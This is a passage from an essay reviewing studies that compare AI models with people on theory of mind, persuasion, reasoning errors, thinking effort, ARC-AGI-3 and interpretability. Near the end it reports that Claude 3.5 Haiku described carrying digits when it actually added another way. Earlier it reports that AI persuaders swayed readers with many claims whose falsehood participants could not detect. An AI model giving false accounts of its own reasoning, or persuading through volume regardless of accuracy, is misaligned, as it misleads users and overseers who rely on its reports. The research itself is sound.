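Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, tested language models on 40 false-belief tasks and reported that the newer ones solved most of them. The first version of OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, solved about 40 per cent. A version from January 2022 solved 70 per cent, which he compared to the performance of six-year-olds, and GPT-3.5, from November 2022, solved 90 per cent. Nobody had designed these models to keep track of beliefs, and Kosinski suggested that they had learned to do so as a by-product of predicting human writing.

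In one test story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, can't see inside it and reads the label. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a 99 per cent probability as the answer to what she believes is in the bag.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to this story and to one about a cat. In the original cat story, John puts the cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box while he is away. After each change, the old answer was wrong, but GPT-3.5 still gave it:

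| Change to the story | Wrong belief | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam: chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam: chocolate | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told Sam that the bag holds popcorn | Sam: chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam: chocolate | 87% |
| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | John: first container | 94% |
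| The cat sits on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | John: basket | 97% |
| Mark phones John to tell him he will move the cat | John: basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark: basket | 99% |

Details unrelated to belief also mattered. An accidental double space in one of Ullman's prompts seems to have flipped an answer.

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than an average score. If a machine gets 100 easy multiplications right and then fails completely at 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply, though its average is 99 per cent.

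In a revised version of *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) replied that eight examples based on two of his 40 tasks can't show how often a model fails. He added that a model may fail for reasons other than lacking theory of mind. He noted that some underprivileged children once failed an intelligence test item because they didn't know what a regatta was, and that GPT-3.5 might similarly not understand transparency. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, found some support for the transparency explanation. Models often failed on the transparent container because they did not infer that a person who sees it will recognise what is inside. But this can't explain all eight failures, since nothing is transparent in the story where Sam writes the label herself.

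Kosinski also made his test harder. Each task now included three extra stories, almost the same as the original, in which the character has no false belief. In the task about Sam, she looks inside the bag, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag holds. All four stories also had a reversed form, with chocolate in a bag labelled "popcorn". The model had to complete two sentences about each of the eight stories, one about the facts and one about the belief, and solved the task only if it got all 16 right. GPT-3.5's score fell from 90 to 20 per cent, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 fell only from 95 to 75 per cent.

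This scoring magnifies small differences in accuracy per sentence. If errors were independent, a model that got 90 per cent of the sentences right would solve 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 19 per cent of the tasks, and one that got 98 per cent right would solve 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 72 per cent. It is also stricter than psychologists' usual scoring for children, so Kosinski's comparison of GPT-4 with six-year-olds may understate the model's ability. Ullman was right that GPT-3.5's success was fragile, but GPT-4 passed most of the controls that GPT-3.5 had failed.

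### A larger comparison with people

In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) widened the comparison to 1,907 people and several kinds of social understanding. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B in 15 separate sessions per test. All three models and nearly all the people got the standard false-belief stories right. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, understanding hints and explaining a set of stories about complicated motives.

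A model might have got these results by remembering the tests, most of which are in published articles. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote new items for each published test, with the same logic but different people and objects. A model that relied on memory should do worse on the new items. GPT-3.5 did worse on them in one test, while GPT-4 did about equally well on the old and new items. Kosinski had taken a similar precaution by having his stories written by an assistant who didn't know the purpose of the research.

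A model that does well on new stories may still have learned the general pattern of such tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of AI systems that act for their users, describes newer tests that vary the questions more systematically and keep them out of the training text. On one test, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B did only slightly better than chance. GPT-4's success therefore depended little on memory of particular items, but it did depend on how familiar the form of the question was.

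People also have trouble with unfamiliar forms of these tests. Strachan and colleagues gave 757 people altered false-belief stories like Ullman's. The GPT models did poorly, as they had for Ullman, but people also failed on half of the alterations. Ullman had assumed that his changes would not matter to anyone with a theory of mind. If adults fail on some of them, a model's failure on those doesn't show that it lacks a theory of mind.

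GPT-4 did worse than people only on the faux pas test. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 scored well below people and GPT-3.5 got almost everything wrong, though both could tell Jill would feel hurt. LLaMA2-70B, the weakest model on the other tests, had a perfect score in all but one session.

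The wrong answers showed that GPT-4 understood more than its score suggested. The GPT models said that the speaker had known in only two of 349 responses. In nearly all their errors, they said that the story didn't give enough information to be sure. When the researchers asked instead whether Lisa more likely knew or didn't know, GPT-4 chose correctly every time.

But a model could also do well on this test by always answering "she didn't know". To check for this, Strachan and colleagues wrote new stories in three versions, in which the speaker's remark suggested that she knew, suggested that she didn't, or gave no clue. GPT-4's answers followed the clues, as people's did. LLaMA2-70B's answers didn't clearly differ between the versions suggesting that she knew and those giving no clue, so its high score on the original test probably came from answering "she didn't know" by default.

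GPT-4 was still more cautious than people. When there was no clue, it did not choose in 42 of 90 responses (47 per cent), compared with 28 of 303 (9 per cent) for people. Strachan and colleagues suspect that this caution comes from training meant to stop the model from making things up. Jill can't leave the question open for long because she has to decide whether to forgive Lisa, but GPT-4 had no such decision to make.

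### Knowing what someone believes and using it

People who realise that a friend is mistaken normally take this into account when they predict what she will do or decide what to say to her, but a language model may not. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SimpleToM* with 1,147 two-sentence stories about everyday life. In one, the crisps in a can have gone mouldy, and Mary takes the can from a supermarket shelf to the till. The researchers asked the model whether Mary is likely to know about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould and, after telling the model that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50 per cent.

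Language models wrote the stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that three human checkers all judged valid. Among the 21 models they tested were these five:

| Model | What the person knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
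| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

A score of 15 per cent is much worse than guessing, so GPT-4o was repeating the same mistake. It blamed characters for ignoring facts that only the reader had been told. In another story, a venomous snake is hidden in Emily's toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control instead of offering to help. When the researchers asked it to reason step by step, it gave the snake as the neighbour's reason, though he could not have seen the snake.

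A small child might make this mistake too, but would probably also say that the neighbour knows about the snake. GPT-4o nearly always recognised that the neighbour didn't know, but then failed to use that fact. Reminding a model of its answer about what the character knew often helped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67 to 97 per cent on predicting what people would do, and from 25 to 84 per cent on judging whether their behaviour was reasonable. GPT-4o reached only 42 per cent on judging behaviour, even with the reminder.

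Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argued that most theory-of-mind tests miss this problem because they come from research on people. We can usually assume that someone who predicts another person's behaviour will also act on the prediction, but we can't assume this of a language model. Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict others "literal" theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to them "functional" theory of mind. They measure the latter by regret, which is the number of points a player loses by not playing as well as possible against a particular partner:

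regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ), summed over all rounds t

Here rₜ is what the player wins in round t and r*ₜ is what the best possible player would win.

In one test, models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win scored 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, the best player chooses paper and scores 1 a round. A random player averages 0, so its regret, the gap between its score and the best possible score, is 1 a round. LLaMA-2 70B predicted the opponent's next move correctly 97 per cent of the time, yet its regret was 0.97 a round, hardly better than random play. If it had acted on its own predictions, its regret would have been only 0.05. Choosing the three moves equally often is the textbook strategy against an unknown opponent, but the model could already predict this opponent's moves.

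The best language model in this experiment, Mixtral, had a regret of 0.54, while a simple program that learned from the previous moves had a regret of 0.08. The program contained no model of a person, or even of an opponent, so low regret in such a simple game is weak evidence of social understanding. High regret after a correct prediction, however, does show that a model isn't using its prediction.

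GPT-4 had a similar weakness in games with a more responsive partner. In *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models*, Elif Akata and colleagues (2025) had models play ten-round games with each other, with simple programs and with people. One was the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to choose the same thing but have different favourites. For example, each player might get 10 points when both choose her favourite, 7 when both choose the other's and none when they choose differently. Players who take turns getting their favourite would average 8.5 points, while a player who always chose her own favourite against a partner who alternated between the two would average only 5.

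GPT-4 tended to insist on its preferred option. It could predict that its partner would alternate, but it didn't alternate itself until the researchers told it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own. In an experiment with 195 people, this instruction also improved GPT-4's coordination with them, and more of them took it for a human.

GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest, but it was unforgiving. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if they cooperate than if they both cheat, but each is tempted to cheat. If its partner cheated once, GPT-4 cheated in every later round. It became more forgiving when told that the other player might make mistakes, a possibility most people would think of themselves.

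These gaps have not closed steadily as models have improved. The newest model Gu and colleagues tested, GPT-5 (August 2025), did worse than o1-preview (September 2024) both at predicting what people would do and at judging whether it was reasonable. *Agentic Large Language Models* still presents the difference between predicting and acting as a weakness of language models in October 2026, but it draws on Riemer and colleagues' experiments with much older models. Developers have released several stronger models since GPT-5, and these results don't show whether those models have the same gap.

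### Feelings and small talk

In emotional-intelligence tests, the test-taker judges what someone in a given situation is likely to feel, or how best to deal with the situation. In *Large Language Models Are Proficient in Solving and Creating Emotional Intelligence Tests*, Katja Schlegel and colleagues (2025) gave five such tests to six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the people in the original studies of the tests. GPT-4 also wrote new questions for each test. When 467 people took the original and new versions, the two were about equally difficult.

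Writing usable new questions takes more than remembering old ones, so this is some evidence against memorisation. But the "right" answer to such a question usually comes from experts or a theory of emotion, and language models have read a great deal of expert advice. A high score shows that a model can recognise good advice about an angry colleague. EVR, the accountant with frontal-lobe damage, also did well on tests of social knowledge but failed to use that knowledge in his own life.

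The Turing test requires a model to hold a conversation instead of answering set questions. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) ran the test with 284 participants. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. If the two were indistinguishable, judges would pick the AI half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 73 per cent of the time and ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time.

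GPT-4.5 had instructions to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. Judges picked it as the human only 36 per cent of the time when it wasn't playing that character. A model can therefore seem human in small talk when someone asks it to, which fits the view that language models play characters. A five-minute conversation is too short to show whether a model would notice over several weeks that a friend had stopped enjoying her job.

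### Changing people's minds

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured social skill by its effects on people. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and a range of models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated the policy again. The researchers compared the change with that after a chat about something unrelated:

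| Persuader | Extra change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped to choose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still had a clear advantage over them afterwards.

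Most of that advantage came from speed. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

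The researchers had also told the AI to persuade by giving information, so it didn't have to work out which approach would persuade people. Its win is therefore weak evidence that it understood its readers better than the debaters did. But even the slowed AI matched some of the world's best debaters, which would be surprising if it had no understanding of what people find convincing.

In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude increased it by about 21 pence. People also rated Claude as more empathetic than the canvassers.

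The effects on opinion mostly faded. Among participants the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The results may not apply to a conversation on someone's doorstep, because everyone in these experiments communicated by text, so the canvassers couldn't use their faces or voices, and the participants had signed up for online studies.

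### Right answers by another route

A model might do all this without thinking about minds as people do. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) responded to Kosinski in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* They pointed out that researchers who study animals try to rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, before they credit an animal with theory of mind, and they want researchers to do the same with language models. Ullman went further, arguing that we could reasonably doubt that a machine had a theory of mind even if it passed every such test, because we also judge minds by how they produce their behaviour. For example, we aren't being rude if we ignore a recorded message that tells us to have a nice day.

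Strachan and colleagues give a reason to expect language models to handle the false-belief task differently from children. The task is hard for a child because she has to set aside what she knows. A language model may have no point of view of its own to set aside, so the task may be easy for it for reasons unrelated to skill. However, GPT-4o's mistake about the snake shows that facts in a story can still interfere with a model's prediction of what a character will do.

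Kosinski answered doubts about "genuine" understanding with a thought experiment. He argued that a perfect artificial copy of a Chinese speaker's brain should count as understanding Chinese, although none of its neurons does. If engineers built up to this copy gradually, from one artificial neuron to a network that can predict Chinese text and then to the finished brain, theory of mind would have to appear somewhere along the way. He left readers to decide whether language models have reached that point. The argument gives no reason to insist on living neurons, but it doesn't show how far along the series a language model is. Tests of behaviour can't show this either, so researchers also look inside models for signs that they keep track of beliefs.

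The prediction that programmed AIs would lack social understanding is therefore wrong about what language models can do. They can explain why Jill was hurt, recommend a sensible reply to an angry colleague and persuade strangers to give money away. The prediction was closer to the truth about how these abilities fit together. Several capable models knew that Mary hadn't seen the mould but, unlike a person, needed a reminder of this before deciding whether to blame her.

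The old prediction still looks right for an AI that has learned nothing from people, such as a program trained only to win at Go.

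## Comparisons of human and AI reasoning and errors

Mistakes reveal more about how a solver works than right answers do. For example, a child who loses count while adding 7 and 5 is adding by counting. Two solvers with the same score may fail on different questions, so researchers studying whether an AI reasons as people do look at which questions it gets wrong and how much work it does on each question.

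### Two solvers with the same score

Suppose a person and an AI each answer the same 100 questions and get 80 right. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that both get a given question wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they will share about 4 errors. If they work in exactly the same way, they could share all 20.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used a measure of this overlap that they call error consistency. Let c be the proportion of questions on which the two solvers are both right or both wrong. Let e be the proportion we would expect by chance if their accuracies are p and q:

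e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)
κ = (c − e) / (1 − e)

For two solvers who each score 80 per cent, e is 0.68. If both fail the same k problems out of 100, the formula simplifies to κ = (k − 4) / 16. So κ is 0 with 4 shared failures, 0.5 with 12 and 1 with 20.

A κ near zero suggests that the methods differ, especially if two people tested on the same questions have a much higher one. A high κ doesn't prove that the methods are the same, because different steps can produce identical outputs. The sorting programs Quicksort and Mergesort do this. Some questions may also be hard for everyone, which would raise κ. Suppose two solvers each fail 36 per cent of the time on half of the questions and 4 per cent of the time on the other half. Both still average 80 per cent correct, but they will share an average of 6 or 7 failures per 100 questions, instead of the 4 expected by chance, even if they have nothing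 else in common.

### Errors in recognising images

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional networks, a type of image-recognition program, which had learned from labelled photographs. In the main experiments, ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. Some pictures combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, as if a cat had an elephant's skin. On these pictures, the error consistency was:

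| Pair | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.33 |
| A person and AlexNet, a network from 2012 | 0.08 |
| A person and ResNet-50, a standard later network | 0.07 |
| A person and CORnet-S, a brain-inspired network | 0.07 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.71 |

The networks failed on much the same pictures as each other, but their errors overlapped with people's hardly more than chance would predict. Networks had become more accurate over the years, but their errors on these pictures and on line drawings had not become more human-like. Only on silhouettes did the more accurate networks also make more human-like errors.

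CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, led a benchmark that compares networks with real brains and behaviour, but it made nearly the same errors as a standard network. These results concern networks from 2020 and earlier that learned only to label photographs, so they are not a guide to systems that learned from human writing.

### Believable conclusions

Language models make some of the same mistakes as people. For example, most people notice that this argument is invalid: all students read, some people who read are professors, therefore some students are professors. The professors who read may not be students. But if "are professors" is replaced with "write essays", many people accept the argument, even though the logic is the same. Psychologists call this a content effect, because the subject of an argument affects how people judge its logic.

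*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) compared people with several language models, including GPT-3.5, on new problems of this kind. Both tended to accept arguments with believable conclusions, whether or not the arguments were valid. They also tended to find the same problems difficult, even after the researchers controlled for believability.

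Lampinen and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Participants must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule. The right choice is D and 7, since a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule, but many people choose D and 3. They do much better if the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. In the study's versions, people and three of the five models clearly did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones. The models were generally more accurate than the people and even more affected by the content.

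Nobody designed the models to have this bias. Later work, which *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews, found it with several other rules of logic. But the bias may be disappearing from the best models. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, tested 14 models on 160 short arguments. They compared accuracy on arguments where logic and believability agree with accuracy on those where they conflict. Five of the models show the range of results:

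| Model | Agree | Conflict | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% | 31.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% | 7.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% | 1.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 75.4% | −13.7 |

Poddar and colleagues concluded that better reasoners rely less on believability. However, the large gaps in accuracy between the "agree" and "conflict" groups are poor evidence of belief bias. Half of the arguments use made-up words such as "blargs", and the researchers counted all of these as unbelievable. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 arguments in the "agree" group are invalid, while 58 of the 78 in the "conflict" group are valid. A program that always answered "invalid" would therefore score 52 points higher on the "agree" group. Llama 3.2 3B came close to this, rejecting 84 per cent of the valid arguments.

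DeepSeek V3.1 is a better example. Each model gave 1,920 answers, and DeepSeek got about 80 wrong, nearly always by rejecting a valid argument. At most 4 per cent of the valid arguments it rejected had believable conclusions, compared with the roughly 25 per cent expected if it had rejected valid arguments at random. So a capable model rarely made mistakes, but it was still more likely to make them when the conclusion was false or meaningless.

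### Thinking time

Reasoning models are language models trained, partly by reward, to write out their reasoning before they answer. The number of tokens in this reasoning is a rough measure of effort, which researchers can compare with the time people take.

According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, Andrea de Varda and colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same set of problems, of seven types, for their 2025 paper *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and puzzles about changing patterns of coloured squares took the most of both.

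Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that the number of tokens DeepSeek-R1 used had an average correlation of 0.57 with human time among problems of the same type. One measure therefore accounts for about a third of the variation in the other (0.57² ≈ 0.32). The correlation between the averages for each type was 0.97, but that figure comes from only seven points.

Some agreement is unsurprising, because a harder problem takes more steps by almost any method. A bigger sum, for example, needs more work both on paper and on a computer. Hu and Wang summarise related objections from three groups of critics. Marin Dujmović argued that similar performance doesn't imply a similar mechanism, and compared the two systems to a bird and a car. Ivan Vankov and colleagues found that a model wrote lengthy working even for 2 + 2. Yueqing Hu questioned whether the written working reflects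 the computation that produces the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that they were claiming a similarity in how much work problems take, not that brains and models use the same algorithm.

Hu and Wang looked for a more specific similarity to people in two open models from OpenAI. People take longer over a sum in digits if they have to carry, but the delay was too small to detect when the sum was in words. The larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote reliably more tokens when it had to carry in digits, but the smaller one did not. A general tendency to write more on longer problems would not easily explain the larger model's result, though people may also have a small delay for sums in words. Hu and Wang also changed the reasoning-effort setting, and the match with people stayed the same. In arithmetic, however, the setting had almost no effect on the number of tokens, so this was a weak test.

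The match seems to depend on how the model learned to reason. In another study that Hu and Wang cite, models trained to copy a reasoning model's written reasoning matched people much less closely than the original model did, with an average correlation of 0.34 instead of 0.64. Training by reward seems to have produced a more human distribution of effort here than imitation did, even though it can make a model's writing less like human writing.

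In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, a replication from September 2026, Arthur gave 120 people and eight models the beginning and end of an everyday story and two explanations of what happened in between. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The better explanation is that his phone rang during a performance, and the other is that he jumped up in front of everyone.

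After allowing for the length of the text, the correlation between tokens and human time ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for the seven reasoning models. It was 0.20 for DeepSeek V3, which is not a reasoning model, but the difference between V3 and DeepSeek-R1 could be due to chance.

Arthur also compared R1's errors with people's. People were right 82.5 per cent of the time on the stories that R1 got right, but 47.8 per cent on those it got wrong. The averages imply that R1 was wrong on about 17 of the 160 stories. Arthur argues that a model that had memorised the answers would not have failed on the same stories as people. This is reasonable, but ambiguous questions may be a simpler reason for part of the overlap. When people split almost evenly between two explanations, the official answer may be no better than the other.

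When a problem becomes very hard, a person can get bored or decide it isn't worth the trouble, while a model may go on writing. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) takes its title from this contrast.

### Probable answers

Training gives language models a tendency to do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability should not matter. This tendency has no obvious counterpart in a careful person. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues predicted it and tested for it, partly by having models decode simple ciphers. For example, a cipher might replace each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet. Decoding it only requires counting back three places, whether the message is an ordinary sentence or a string of unrelated words. The models were still more accurate when the decoded message was more probable.

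An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model's decoding favours the correct message over a similar wrong one by 20 to 1, but the wrong message is 100 times as common in human writing. If the model combines the two kinds of evidence, the odds in favour of the correct message become 20 to 100, and the model will give it about one time in six. If the correct message is instead the one that is 100 times as common, the odds in its favour are 2,000 to 1.

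People do something similar when they don't notice a missing word as they read. But a person with a pencil and plenty of time can ignore what she expects the message to say and decode it letter by letter.

The same tendency might explain why models accept believable conclusions, since a believable sentence is usually also a probable one. If so, people would make this mistake because of what they believe about students, while models would make it because of what people tend to write about students. The two causes are hard to separate in a test, because people mostly write what they believe.

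In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The model still scored substantially better when the answer was probable, and it used more tokens when the answer was improbable. But it was less affected than earlier models by how common the task was. Training by reward had therefore reduced the influence of text prediction without removing it. OpenAI has since released several generations of stronger models, which may be even less affected.

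### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, so a player has to learn by trying things.

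The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a typical successful person completes a level in h actions and the AI needs a, its score for that level is:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

An AI that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 scores only 1 per cent. The foundation reports that humans can solve all of the games, but this means that at least two of about ten testers completed each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

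When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score was 0.50 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. A harness is the program that connects a model to the game. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it gets too long.

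This memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the Standard harness. The article also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Sol used the Standard harness.

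OpenAI had noticed the problem in July. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the game once the record grew long. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. A person who forgot her plans after every move would also have trouble learning a game. Some of the gap between people and AI in the spring therefore came from the test conditions, though Astra's 62.7 per cent shows that the models had also improved a great deal.

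A harness can also supply part of the strategy. *ARC-AGI-3* describes one that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game. On another game, Opus scored 0.0 per cent with or without the harness.

### A high score by another method

Astra's high score does not show that it plays as people do. With the adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize also reports that it kept notes in its own compact, precise shorthand, which few people would do while playing a game. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", meant lengthening one coloured mechanism and shortening another.

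The score counts actions but not thinking, so an AI could work through thousands of possible plans between two moves without penalty. The human testers had little reason to plan so carefully, because they earned $5 for each game they completed, however many moves it took. Pressing a key to see what happens is often quicker for a person than working it out. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost about $340 a game, compared with $13 to $18 for a human tester.

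Practice could also produce a high score. The foundation believes that developers had, deliberately or not, trained their models on many puzzles like those in its two earlier tests. During one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the tests' standard colour code without having been given it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) suggests that much of the improvement on the public leaderboards may have come from training on huge numbers of artificial examples. Keeping the games private prevents a model from memorising them, but it can't stop a developer from training a model on thousands of similar games. A human tester who has never seen such a game has had no comparable practice.

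### Which differences shrink

As models improve, gaps in accuracy tend to close, at least on tasks with a clear right answer, and some human-like mistakes disappear. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* reports that such mistakes appeared in earlier language models and disappeared in ChatGPT. A model that almost never mistakes a believable conclusion for a valid one reasons more logically than most people, and so less like them. As models become more capable, their answers become more like people's only where people are right.

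Extra reasoning can also make models less easily influenced by nudges, which are ways of arranging a choice that influence people without removing any options, such as ticking a box in advance. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports that the strongest models could become about as resistant to nudges as people if they reasoned more, though people are still influenced by them. But with one option preselected, even a low level of reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much as the minimum level for GPT-5.

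Differences in method are more persistent. Reasoning reduced the effect of answer probability on o1 but did not remove it, and Astra still depended heavily on how its harness handled memory. In March, the ARC Prize Foundation argued that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, was limited to subjects that its training had covered and whose answers a computer could check. Astra's success in games it had not seen weakens that claim. But a computer can easily check the result of a game with fixed rules and a clear win, so the claim could still hold for less well-defined problems.

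Near-perfect scores also make the methods harder to compare. If a person and an AI each miss one question out of 100, they would miss the same one by chance in about one of every 100 such tests. Even if they did, one shared mistake is too little evidence that they reason alike.

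## Measurements inside AI models

When there are too few mistakes to compare, researchers can still study how an AI arrives at its answers. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers that each change the numbers. The numbers that leave the last layer determine the probabilities for the next token. Researchers can record all these numbers, known as the model's activity. They can also change some of them partway through and see whether the answer changes.

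Researchers use this access in two ways. They trace which parts of the model's activity cause an answer, then ask whether a person would take similar steps. They also compare the model's activity with recordings from human brains, or its judgements of similarity with people's. Tracing gives better evidence of how the model reaches an answer, because if changing part of the activity changes the answer, the model was using that part, whereas a comparison finds only a correlation.

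### Tracing an answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, produced its answers. A single neuron in such a network takes part in many unrelated jobs, so its activity is hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a substitute network to do the same work with 30 million "features", few of which are active at once. Many features stand for something a person can name, such as Texas. The researchers drew a diagram of the features that led to an answer, then weakened or replaced the corresponding activity in the original model to check the diagram.

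For example, Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The diagram showed "Dallas" activating "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together leading to "Austin". It also showed a shortcut to the answer, which the model may have memorised from a similar sentence. When the researchers replaced "Texas" with "California" inside the model, it answered "Sacramento". A person who had to work out the answer would probably also think of Texas first.

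### How Claude added 36 and 59

At school, children learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing down 5, carrying 1, and then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Haiku also gets 95, but it doesn't carry. Two sets of features work at the same time. One set responds to a number near 36 and a number near 60, and produces an estimate near 92. The other responds to one number ending in 6 and the other ending in 9, and produces a last digit of 5. Later features combine the two results.

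This works because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95. The estimate can be wrong by several units, as it was here, without affecting the answer.

Suppose, as a simplification, that the model picks the number ending in 5 closest to its estimate. An estimate of 89 would then give 85, the same wrong answer a child gets by forgetting to carry. An estimate of 101 would give 105, which forgetting to carry can't produce. So the two methods would share some mistakes but not others.

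The researchers also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to add through whatever adjustments made its answers correct. Its explanation sounds human because people wrote the ones it imitated, but it is a false account of what the model did.

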